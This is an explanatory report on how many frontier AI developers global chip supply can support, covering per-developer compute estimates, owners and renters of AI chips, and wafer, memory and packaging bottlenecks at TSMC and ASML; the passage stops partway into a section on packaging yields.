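# How many frontier AI developers can the world's chip supply sustain?

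## Why would chip supply limit the number of frontier developers?

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models which compete with the best in the world at the time of release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Each leading model is the product of a frontier training run, a final, very large computation in which many thousands of AI chips work together for weeks or months. AI chips are processors built for this kind of work, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Compute is the computing power a developer has to train, study or run its models.

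A developer needs chips for much more than the final training run. Experiments and data generation also take compute, and together with training they make up R&D compute. Running a finished model to answer users or do tasks, called inference, requires additional compute. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025.

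Very few companies can make the chips that frontier AI developers need, and nearly all the developers depend on the same few. If those companies' output is limited and each developer needs a lot of it, the supply can support only so many developers. How well this simple argument holds depends on who counts as a frontier developer, where the shortages are and how much compute a developer needs to compete.

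### Two lists of frontier developers

We can identify frontier developers by ranking their models or by ranking how many chips they have. Epoch AI (2026) allows for both, since its term in principle covers the developers with the most compute and also those with less compute whose models are globally competitive, such as the leading Chinese labs.

Epoch estimates that, of five American developers in December 2025, OpenAI had the most compute and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), had the least, with roughly a third as much as OpenAI. Epoch's ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so heavily that either could have been first. Epoch has so far covered only American developers in detail, though it believes these five had more compute than any other developer.

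A common reference for model quality is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs models through a set of tests and combines the results into one score. The July ranking below comes from the company's *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), and the September ranking comes from its announcement of a revised index (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

| Place | Compute in use, December 2025 | Test scores, 17 July 2026 | Test scores, 4 September 2026 |
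|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| 2 | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 3 | Anthropic | Moonshot AI | Meta |
| 4 | Meta | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI |
| 5 | SpaceXAI | Z.ai and Meta (tied) | Moonshot AI |
| 6 | | | Z.ai |
| 7 | | | Google |

Moonshot AI and Z.ai are Chinese developers, and neither is among the five developers with the most compute. Google, second in compute, ranked seventh in the September test scores. Part of this mismatch is due to timing, because the compute estimates are seven to nine months older than the test scores. Around the end of 2025, the top three developers were OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in that order, both by compute and on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of quality that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.7, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 149.6.

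Quality rankings change quickly, though, and depend on the test. In early June 2026 only two labs had a model above 50 on the Intelligence Index. By mid-July six did, but Google was not among them. By 17 November Google ranked third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). That same week, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported a ranking based on users' blind votes that had Google first, Meta fourth and Anthropic's newest model seventh, with no Chinese model in the top twenty. A count of frontier developers in any one month could easily be off by two or three a few months later.

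California law defines frontier developers by compute. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. An earlier version of the bill set that threshold at $100 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Compute is a practical measure for lawmakers because a developer can work out before training how many operations a run will take, whereas nobody knows in advance where the model will rank.

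But a compute threshold can miss good models. Epoch estimates that V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about a tenth of California's threshold. The model scored 149.7 on Epoch's index, compared with 150.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 was already eight months old, though, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a day before V4-Pro, scored 158.6. Whether DeepSeek was a frontier developer that spring depends on how close to the best model a developer's model has to be.

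V4-Pro is also an open-weight model, meaning that DeepSeek published its trained parameters for anyone to run. Open-weight models further complicate the count of frontier developers, because they let companies that have never paid for a frontier training run offer something fairly near the frontier. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, has the same effect.

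### One chip from design to data centre

Google designs the TPUv7, and Broadcom, an American chip company, has the chips made and delivers them to Google. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Broadcom delivered roughly 800,000 TPUs of all types in one recent quarter. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips that other companies use and sells them under its own name. None of the three owns a factory that could make these processors.

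TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures AI chips by using lithography machines to print circuits, layer by layer, on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The finest layers require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. Wafers of the most advanced generations (5, 3 and 2 nanometres) are called leading-edge logic. TSMC also manufactures phone and PC processors, which compete with AI chips for space in its factories.

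AI processors are so fast that they would sit idle much of the time if they used ordinary memory. They therefore need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory dies stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Each new generation of AI chip tends to use more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the older H200.

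Next, advanced packaging joins the processor dies and memory stacks in one unit. The dominant version is TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC therefore both makes the TPU's processor dies and packages them with the memory.

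The chip then goes into a server, and the server into a data centre with enough electricity and cooling to run it. The chip's owner is usually a hyperscaler, one of the largest data centre operators: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that these five own over 70% of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud companies, so Anthropic's work may well run on a Google TPU.

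A shortage at any step of production limits the supply of finished chips, and the step in shortest supply changes over time. Epoch found that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory after that. Spending more also helps at some steps more than others. The four leading American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took only about 11% of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding phone makers. But they took nearly the whole supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second half of 2025, which left hardly anyone to outbid. More memory then had to come from new production lines, and some customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's, including the ASML machines.

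### How to count chips

AI chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing capacity. Capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e) instead. One H100e is the peak 8-bit arithmetic speed of an Nvidia H100, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives as 1,979 trillion operations per second. A TPUv7's peak speed is about 2.3 times as high, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. Chips run real workloads below their peak speed, by an amount that depends on the memory, network and software, so two fleets of the same size in H100e may do rather different amounts of useful work.

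It also matters whether a figure refers to a year's production or to the compute stock, which is all the AI chips operating at a given date. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But chips spend time with server assemblers and then wait for installation. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of the year if that takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The difference between those two estimates is more than twice Epoch's estimate of OpenAI's compute at the time.

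Epoch also estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, which means two thirds of the chips at the end of the year were new. At that rate of growth, a developer that gets a poor share of one year's output quickly falls behind, even if it had many chips before, and a newcomer that gets a good share can catch up quickly despite how expensive the equipment is.

### Three ceilings

Three different limits could keep the number of frontier developers down, and people who talk about a chip shortage often run them together.

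Memory and packaging capacity is full, so no amount of money can produce another million H100 equivalents this quarter, and one developer can get more chips only if someone else gets fewer. Epoch estimates that the five richest developers together used less than half of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to recommender systems, video generation, cloud customers and smaller AI companies. Frontier developers can therefore still grow for a time by taking chips from other uses rather than from each other, but they will have to pay more for them. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May.

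The financial ceiling applies when chips are available but a would-be competitor cannot pay for enough of them. In May 2026, capital spending on AI, which covers long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment, was heading towards a rate of $1 trillion a year. That is almost 1% of the world's economic output, and it took up most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers behind it. A developer that rents computing capacity avoids the building costs but still has to pay for its use. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in testimony that its compute bill for 2026 would come to $50 billion, three times as much as the year before. An independent developer has to persuade investors to provide such sums, whereas one inside Google or Meta can draw on advertising profits.

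Investors will want their money back, so limited revenue puts a commercial ceiling on the number of developers. Most of the cost of reaching the frontier comes before the first customer pays, and it is about the same whether the model wins a tenth of the market or half of it. A market of a given size can therefore repay that cost for only a limited number of developers. Even if factories could make enough chips for ten developers and lenders were willing to fund them, there might be enough customers for only four.

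A deal from the spring of 2026 shows how the commercial limit can shift chips between developers. SpaceXAI, itself a frontier developer, agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion within a single quarter, and it could evidently value the chips more highly than SpaceXAI did. This is only one contract, and SpaceXAI remained a frontier developer, with a large expansion of Colossus 2 planned at the time. Still, nearly half of the compute it had used at the end of 2025 went to a competitor without any cut in chip production.

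The physical and financial limits also affect each other. A chip shortage raises prices, which tightens the financial limit for the developers with the least money, but developers with high revenue can outbid other buyers.

### Why the number matters

A government can supervise three frontier AI companies more easily than fifteen. With three, it can get to know each company, send inspectors to all of them and notice when one starts a large training run. Agreements between developers, such as holding back a dangerous capability until they have tested it, also get harder as the group grows. Three developers make three pairs that have to trust each other, while ten make forty-five, and if even one developer breaks the agreement, the others have a reason to stop following it.

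Having so few developers also concentrates power. If much of the economy relies on a technology with three suppliers, each can raise prices, choose whom to serve and bargain hard with the government that regulates it. Customers have fewer alternatives if one supplier's models turn out to have a serious flaw. A small number doesn't guarantee cooperation either, since three developers in two rival countries may find it harder to agree than six in one country. How to weigh these considerations is a political judgement, but either way it matters whether the world is heading for two frontier developers or ten.

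The number of frontier developers that chip supply can sustain depends on how much compute each one needs. Four million H100e would be enough for one developer that needs all of them, or for eight that need half a million each. The evidence on how much a developer needs is mixed. DeepSeek's V3.2, from December 2025, scored 146.6 on Epoch's index, close to the 147.1 scored by xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025. Epoch estimates that V3.2 used about a hundredth of Grok 4's training compute, though its estimate for Grok 4 is speculative. This suggests that a developer can need relatively little compute, at least if it arrives a few months late. But OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2024 and again in 2025. Frontier developers have to compete with the best models of the time, so when the leaders multiply their compute, the amount that the others need probably rises too. More chips make room for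 more developers only if supply grows faster than the amount each developer needs.

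## Who uses the world's AI chips today?

The table shows Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates of how much compute the five American developers it covers had at the end of 2025, alongside rougher estimates for the end of 2024. The estimates include every chip a developer had available for research, training and inference, whether owned or rented, in use or idle.

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% range, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
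|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Power capacity disclosed by OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
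| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Chip counts at its own data centres |

Developers rarely say which chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates their holdings from what they or others do reveal, mostly electricity and spending. According to its *AI Chip Users* (2026), the ranges come from a simulation that picks a plausible value for every uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The estimate in the table is the middle result, and 90% of the results lie within the range. Some of the inputs are guesses, so the ranges are partly guesses too.

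### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.7 million H100e

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its capacity over several years, measured in electrical power. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into H100e, we need to know which chips OpenAI has and how much power each one uses.

Epoch AI estimates that an H100, with its share of the server around it, draws 1,275 watts. Other computing equipment in the data centre adds about 14%, bringing the total to 1,453 watts, so one megawatt can run about 690 H100s. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, draws 2,090 watts counted the same way but is 2.53 times as fast as an H100. A megawatt of GB200s therefore provides about 1,210 H100-equivalents (H100e).

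OpenAI mostly rents chips on multi-year contracts, so Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix Nvidia sold that year. Under that assumption, OpenAI had roughly three chips of the older Hopper generation (H100s and H200s) for every two Blackwells at the end of 2025. That mix provides about 945 H100e per megawatt, or about 1.8 million H100e for 1,900 megawatts. Epoch's full model gives 1.74 million, partly because it also includes some A100s, which are older and less efficient.

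The estimate of OpenAI's computing capacity depends heavily on what the company meant by 1.9 gigawatts. If the figure includes cooling and other building loads, less power was left for the chips, and OpenAI may have had only a little over 1 million H100e. Epoch gives this reading a 10% chance, since technology companies more often quote the power of the computing equipment alone. OpenAI would also have got less computing out of each megawatt if chips took a long time to install, because fewer Blackwells would have been running by December.

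OpenAI's cloud spending, reportedly $16.3 billion in 2025, provides a check on the estimate from power. Epoch estimated the company's spending rate at the end of the year and divided it by the going hourly price of a GPU, which gave 1.64 million H100e, with a range of 1.14 to 2.41 million. That is very close to the power estimate. For the end of 2024, however, the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method only 384,000, so the close match for 2025 may be partly luck.

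### Where the other estimates are weakest

The figure for Anthropic is based on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an interest in making its competitor look small, and Epoch allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch assumes that about half of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide fewer H100e per megawatt than Nvidia's Blackwells. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million H100e to 1.11 million, so this assumption has little effect.

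Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill is harder to explain, because it was only 42% of OpenAI's, although by the memo's figures Anthropic had about three quarters as much power. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips, since Trainiums and TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's GPUs. Evidence from the data centres suggests that Anthropic's capacity was closer to three quarters of OpenAI's than to 42%. Epoch estimates that a single Amazon campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e. Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere.

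Nobody outside Google knows how the company divides its chips, so Google DeepMind's share is an estimate. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch estimates that 3.4 million of them were running. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud, which includes business customers' use of DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's work took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the total.

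The true share could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement, because training would then use most of the half that doesn't go to cloud and leave little for consumer chatbots, search and advertising.

Meta's case is similar. It had about 1.7 million H100e of its own running. Epoch assigns 52% of these to Meta Superintelligence Labs, plus about 90,000 H100e that Meta may have rented. The 52% relies on analysts' estimates, some of them offhand remarks on a podcast, and Epoch describes this input as "vibe-sy". The lab's share could have been anywhere from 33% to 80%.

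SpaceXAI's computing capacity is much easier to estimate because its parent company has disclosed a lot about its data centres. Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, and the first phase of Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s. Together they provided 554,000 H100e, and SpaceXAI probably had about 60,000 more, mostly from cloud companies. Epoch's documentation gives a slightly higher total of 635,000, which allows for a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's second phase was already running.

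The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic also probably understates OpenAI's compute. Cloud companies run both developers' models for their own customers. Anthropic pays for that compute, so Epoch's estimate includes it. OpenAI did not pay for the chips on which Microsoft ran OpenAI's models, so its 1.9 gigawatts probably exclude them. Including them could add up to about 25% to OpenAI's total.

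### Less than half of the stock

The five estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e, which was 38% of the world's operating stock if 16 million H100e were running, or 51% if only 12 million were. But the 12 million figure is based on chips taking longer to install, in which case Google and Meta also had fewer chips running. Roughly correcting for that lowers the 51% to about 47%. So the five probably used less than half of the operating stock, as Epoch AI also concluded in May 2026, though not necessarily by much.

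These five developers' share of the world's AI compute is rising. They had about 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, and their compute roughly quadrupled over the next year while the world's stock tripled. The 2024 figures are weak, especially for Google DeepMind, but OpenAI's growth is fairly well documented and was faster than the world's.

In principle, 16 million H100e would have been enough for nine developers the size of OpenAI, or 26 the size of SpaceXAI, but other users already had most of those chips. Meta used roughly 0.8 million H100e for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see and now use large models of the same general type as chatbots. Google ran about 1.8 million H100e outside DeepMind for its own recommender systems, search and other products, and for cloud customers, including Anthropic.

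That leaves about 7 million H100e, for which nobody has published a full breakdown. Some of this compute belongs to smaller developers of language models and to companies that run open-weight models. Other users generate images and video, or apply AI to biology and robotics. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute.

Frontier developers could not get all of this compute by offering slightly more money. Meta's recommender systems support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year, so Meta would give up a lot by handing the chips that run them to its own AI lab, let alone to a competitor. Smaller cloud customers are probably easier to outbid once their contracts end.

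### Owners and renters

The companies that own the most AI chips are often not the ones that use the most. Google owns about a quarter of the world's total, more than any other company, according to Epoch AI. Its 5 million H100e were nearly three times what OpenAI used, yet DeepMind may have had less compute than OpenAI. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also own many chips, but none of them has an AI lab among the five. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft and Amazon do have labs, but these appear much less advanced than Google's and Meta's and presumably use much less compute.

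Outside the hyperscalers, the most important owners are probably the "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in AI. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data centres and likely owned more compute than xAI at the end of 2025. About 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to projects that governments outside the United States support or help arrange, though companies seem to own most of those chips.

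Renting has let OpenAI and Anthropic grow without first building their own data centres, and contracts of about five years give them some security. But the owner may also be a competitor. Google rents chips to Anthropic that DeepMind could otherwise use, so it has to weigh the rent against the progress of its own models. If Google kept more of its chips, Anthropic would have to find others. That is one reason to rent from several companies, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do.

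The division between owners and renters is also becoming less clear. Google itself agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October 2026. In June, Broadcom arranged $35 billion of financing for a one-gigawatt deployment for Anthropic, and it has begun shipping OpenAI's own chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026).

### Growth since the end of 2025

The world's compute has kept growing, though a little more slowly than in 2025. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) uses Epoch's chip sales data to estimate that total computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. Chip makers had sold about 16 million H100e by the end of September 2025. If capacity kept growing at this rate, they had sold about 42 million by the end of September 2026. Assuming installation takes a quarter, roughly that much should be running at the end of 2026.

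Quarterly sales suggest about the same growth. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Chip makers sold roughly 13 million H100e in 2025. At the current rate, they would sell about 33 million in 2026, bringing the total to 53 million, 2.7 times what it was a year before. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by July.

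Broadcom's deliveries of Google's TPU chips, by contrast, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports. The third-quarter deliveries provided more computing power than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

All these totals could change. Most ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two, and it does not subtract retired chips, although these are probably few. Past revisions have been large. In January 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate of Google's TPU compute by 36%, and in March it cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon published figures.

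H100e may also understate the growth in useful work the chips can do. Li estimates that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task in many steps, grew 4.6 times in the year that computing capacity grew 2.6 times. H100e counts only arithmetic operations, but inference often depends on how fast a chip can move data to and from memory and to other chips. A developer can therefore serve many more users than the growth in its H100e suggests. H100e is a better guide for training, where arithmetic is usually the limit.

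Epoch has not yet published estimates of each developer's compute for the end of 2026. In May it expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have roughly four times as much by then as a year earlier, partly because outside forecasters thought each would reach 5 to 6 gigawatts. This is fairly consistent with their spending on compute, which is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, while chips keep getting cheaper for their speed. SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026, even after it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

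If OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute in 2026, they will end the year with nearly 12 million H100e between them, or about 28% of the world's operating stock, up from 18% a year earlier. They can't keep gaining share at this rate for long. Epoch calculated that if two developers start with 20% of the stock and quadruple their compute every year while the stock triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. If the stock grows only 2.6 times a year, they would reach 80% in just over three years. Well before then, they would have to take chips from uses as profitable as Meta's advertising, and afterwards their compute could grow hardly any faster than the chip factories' output.

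## How fast can wafer and packaging capacity for AI chips grow?

In 2025, AI chips used a small share of the world's leading-edge logic capacity but most of its advanced packaging capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading American designers of AI chips used about 10% of leading-edge wafers that year, up from about 7% in 2024, and about 87% of the capacity for CoWoS, an advanced packaging technology.

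Epoch AI has also published figures of 11% and 12% for wafers, and from 80% to over 90% for CoWoS. The figures differ partly because of timing. The 12% figure is based on TSMC making the logic dies about 16 weeks before the designer ships the chip, and the 10% figure is based on 10 weeks. Because output is growing fast, a longer lag means dividing by a smaller supply, which raises the share.

### Outbidding the phone makers

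Epoch calculates the number of wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process generation by an estimated price per wafer (about $20,000 for 3 nanometres and $17,500 for 5). It then adds roughly a tenth for other manufacturers, which gives about 3.8 million leading-edge wafers worldwide in 2025. The four AI chip designers took about 380,000 of these. Apple probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four combined.

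AI chip designers could easily afford to outbid the makers of phones and PCs. The four designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, but only $7 billion of that went on logic, so a doubling of wafer prices would have raised their component costs by just 13%.

AI chip production now has less room to grow because the chips are moving to a generation that phone makers also want. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use the 5-nanometre family, but its Rubin chips and Google's TPUv7 use 3 nanometres. The world produced only about 1.4 million 3-nanometre wafers in 2025. If all of that year's AI chips had used them, they would have taken 27% of the supply. The four designers' use of logic wafers roughly doubled in 2025, and another doubling would take it to over half of that year's 3-nanometre output.

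TSMC's factories have little spare capacity left. According to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and have run at around 100% or more since the end of that year, partly because the company has put off maintenance. Some of the growth in wafer output in 2025 therefore came from running existing lines harder, which TSMC can't repeat.

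TSMC considers more than price when it allocates capacity. CNAS reports that TSMC keeps capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, and that it reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because his customers could not survive it.

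### What TSMC is building

TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, up from the $52–56 billion it planned in January. Of that, 70–80% is for advanced wafer production and 10–20% is for packaging, testing and other items combined. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said inflation had raised the price of tools, so some of the increase won't add capacity.

The financial journalist 张, in *台积电法说会*, reported from the company's October call that nearly 20 factories were under construction. TSMC plans 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, and another five or six abroad. For 3 nanometres, the dates are fairly firm:

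| New 3-nanometre factory | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional factory | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre tools to make 3-nanometre wafers, which increases the supply for AI chips but adds little to total leading-edge capacity. Its newer 2-nanometre lines are growing faster. They brought in 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and TSMC expects their yearly capacity to more than double in 2027.

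At a conference in the spring, TSMC showed 2-nanometre capacity growing about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, and combined 3- and 5-nanometre capacity growing about 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. When an analyst asked in July whether those numbers still held, Wei said only that they were now bigger.

Larger budgets won't produce many more wafers before 2028, though. CNAS says a factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. Wei says a new generation of technology takes five to seven years from development to volume production. According to CNAS, customers have already booked TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity through 2028, and they booked all of a planned fourth factory in Arizona before construction began. In July TSMC raised its planned Arizona investment by $100 billion to $265 billion, but it gave no schedule for the new plants.

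### Why chipmakers hold back

TSMC could have built more capacity sooner. CNAS found that TSMC's capital spending, like that of the big memory makers, was lower in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had started the AI boom at the end of 2022. Much of today's shortage stems from the lower spending in those two years.

The pandemic had given chipmakers a reason to be careful about expanding. Carmakers and electronics companies cancelled orders in 2020, ran short of chips when sales recovered, and then over-ordered to make sure they got enough. Chipmakers expanded to meet those orders and ended up with idle factories.

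Wei has a similar worry about AI. He said in July that each customer gives him an honest forecast, but "you put all the truth together, it's not a truth." If five companies each expect to win a third of the same market, a factory built for all five will have too much capacity. TSMC therefore discounts the forecasts and checks how customers' data centres are progressing, so that its chips don't end up in storage.

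Building too little capacity has been less costly for TSMC than building too much. TSMC still has to pay for the equipment in an empty factory, while customers that can't get enough wafers have few other places to go. Wei said that a customer needs about five years to learn a new supplier's technology, test it and start volume production. That protects TSMC for a while, but a long shortage gives customers a reason to start switching.

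TSMC seems to have become less cautious during 2026. Its capital spending had stayed at around 30% of revenue for three years, according to *TSMC Q1 Earnings* in the newsletter techsoda. Its current budget is about 35% of the roughly $176 billion in 2026 sales that its results and forecasts imply. But TSMC did not raise the budget again in October, when it lifted its forecast for the year's sales growth to 44% (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). Analysts expect capital spending of $75–90 billion in 2027, according to 张, while TSMC says it is too early to give a number.

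### ASML and the rival factories

To expand faster, TSMC would need more machines from ASML, which makes only a few dozen extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines a year. ASML planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). In October, it said that this would not fully meet demand in either year and that it was looking for ways to expand further (Evertiq, 2026, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*). Some customers already want to place orders for 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*).

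ASML's EUV machines run for many years, so each year's deliveries add to a growing fleet. If deliveries stayed flat, the fleet would grow by a smaller percentage every year. To keep the fleet growing by 30% a year, ASML would eventually have to increase deliveries by 30% a year. Some of the machines also go to memory makers, and newer generations of logic tend to need more EUV exposures per wafer. Both reduce the number of logic wafers the fleet can produce, while better machines and shorter stoppages increase it. Overall, 30% a year looks like a generous upper limit on long-term growth in leading-edge wafer capacity.

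In July TSMC said it foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion plans. By October it acknowledged that equipment was in short supply, but said it had prepared well in advance with its suppliers. TSMC may well get the machines it has planned for but be unable to get many more at short notice.

TSMC's rivals draw on the same supply of chipmaking machines. Epoch assumes TSMC has 85–95% of the world's capacity at 5 nanometres and below, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else, mainly Samsung and Intel. If they doubled their output, the world would have about 10% more leading-edge wafers, which is less than TSMC adds in six months when it grows 25% a year. Samsung can invest its large profits from memory chips, and Intel has the support of the American government, so they could matter more in the 2030s.

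Elon Musk wants to build his own chip factories in a project called Terafab. In October Wei said that TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, provided that TSMC ran the plant. Such a deal would shorten the years of learning a newcomer faces, but the plant would still need ASML's machines. TSMC is also considering a site in Texas.

Intel may help sooner with packaging. Its EMIB-T technology offers another way to join logic and memory, and Wei said he welcomed it because packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. If Intel packages more chips, TSMC can sell more wafers.

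### CoWoS capacity since 2023

TSMC does not publish its monthly CoWoS capacity, so the figures come from analysts and the press. Epoch collected analysts' estimates for the ends of 2023, 2024 and 2025. For 2026, TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) cites an investor estimate reported in the Taiwanese press. For 2027, Chen (2026) reports what she calls market chatter in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*.

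| Date | CoWoS wafers a month at TSMC | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Analysts' estimates |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Analysts' estimates |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Analysts' estimates |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | Investors' estimate in the press |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | Market rumour |

The estimate for 2026 is uncertain, since Epoch's sources had expected only 90,000–110,000 by the end of that year. TSMC has said only that capacity will grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. At 80% a year, capacity would grow 19-fold over those five years, so reaching 200,000 wafers in 2027 would imply a starting point of about 10,600 in 2022. That fits well with 13,000–16,000 at the end of 2023, so the rumour is at least consistent with what TSMC has said.

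Packaging has grown much faster than wafer production because it is easier to expand. Chen puts lead times for packaging equipment at seven to nine months or more, while a wafer factory takes years. Outside packaging companies can also do some of the work. TrendForce reports an estimate that they will add capacity for 50,000–60,000 wafers a month in 2026, which would bring the industry total close to 200,000.

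Even so, the shortage has lasted longer than many expected. Epoch's data suggest that it eased during 2025, when the four designers' share of CoWoS capacity fell from 99% in the first quarter to about 84% in the last. In May 2026 CNAS still described packaging as easing, though it noted that analysts had reportedly cut their forecast for Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because of a lack of CoWoS. By July TSMC's CoWoS capacity was "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). It was still short in September, along with 3 and 2 nanometre capacity (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). TrendForce expects the severe shortage to begin easing by 2027.

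### From packaging wafers to H100-equivalents

Epoch estimates how many chips, such as Nvidia's B200 (the GPU in GB200 servers), a given number of packaging wafers will yield. It multiplies the number of wafers by the number of packages that fit on each one and by the yield, which is the share of packages that work.

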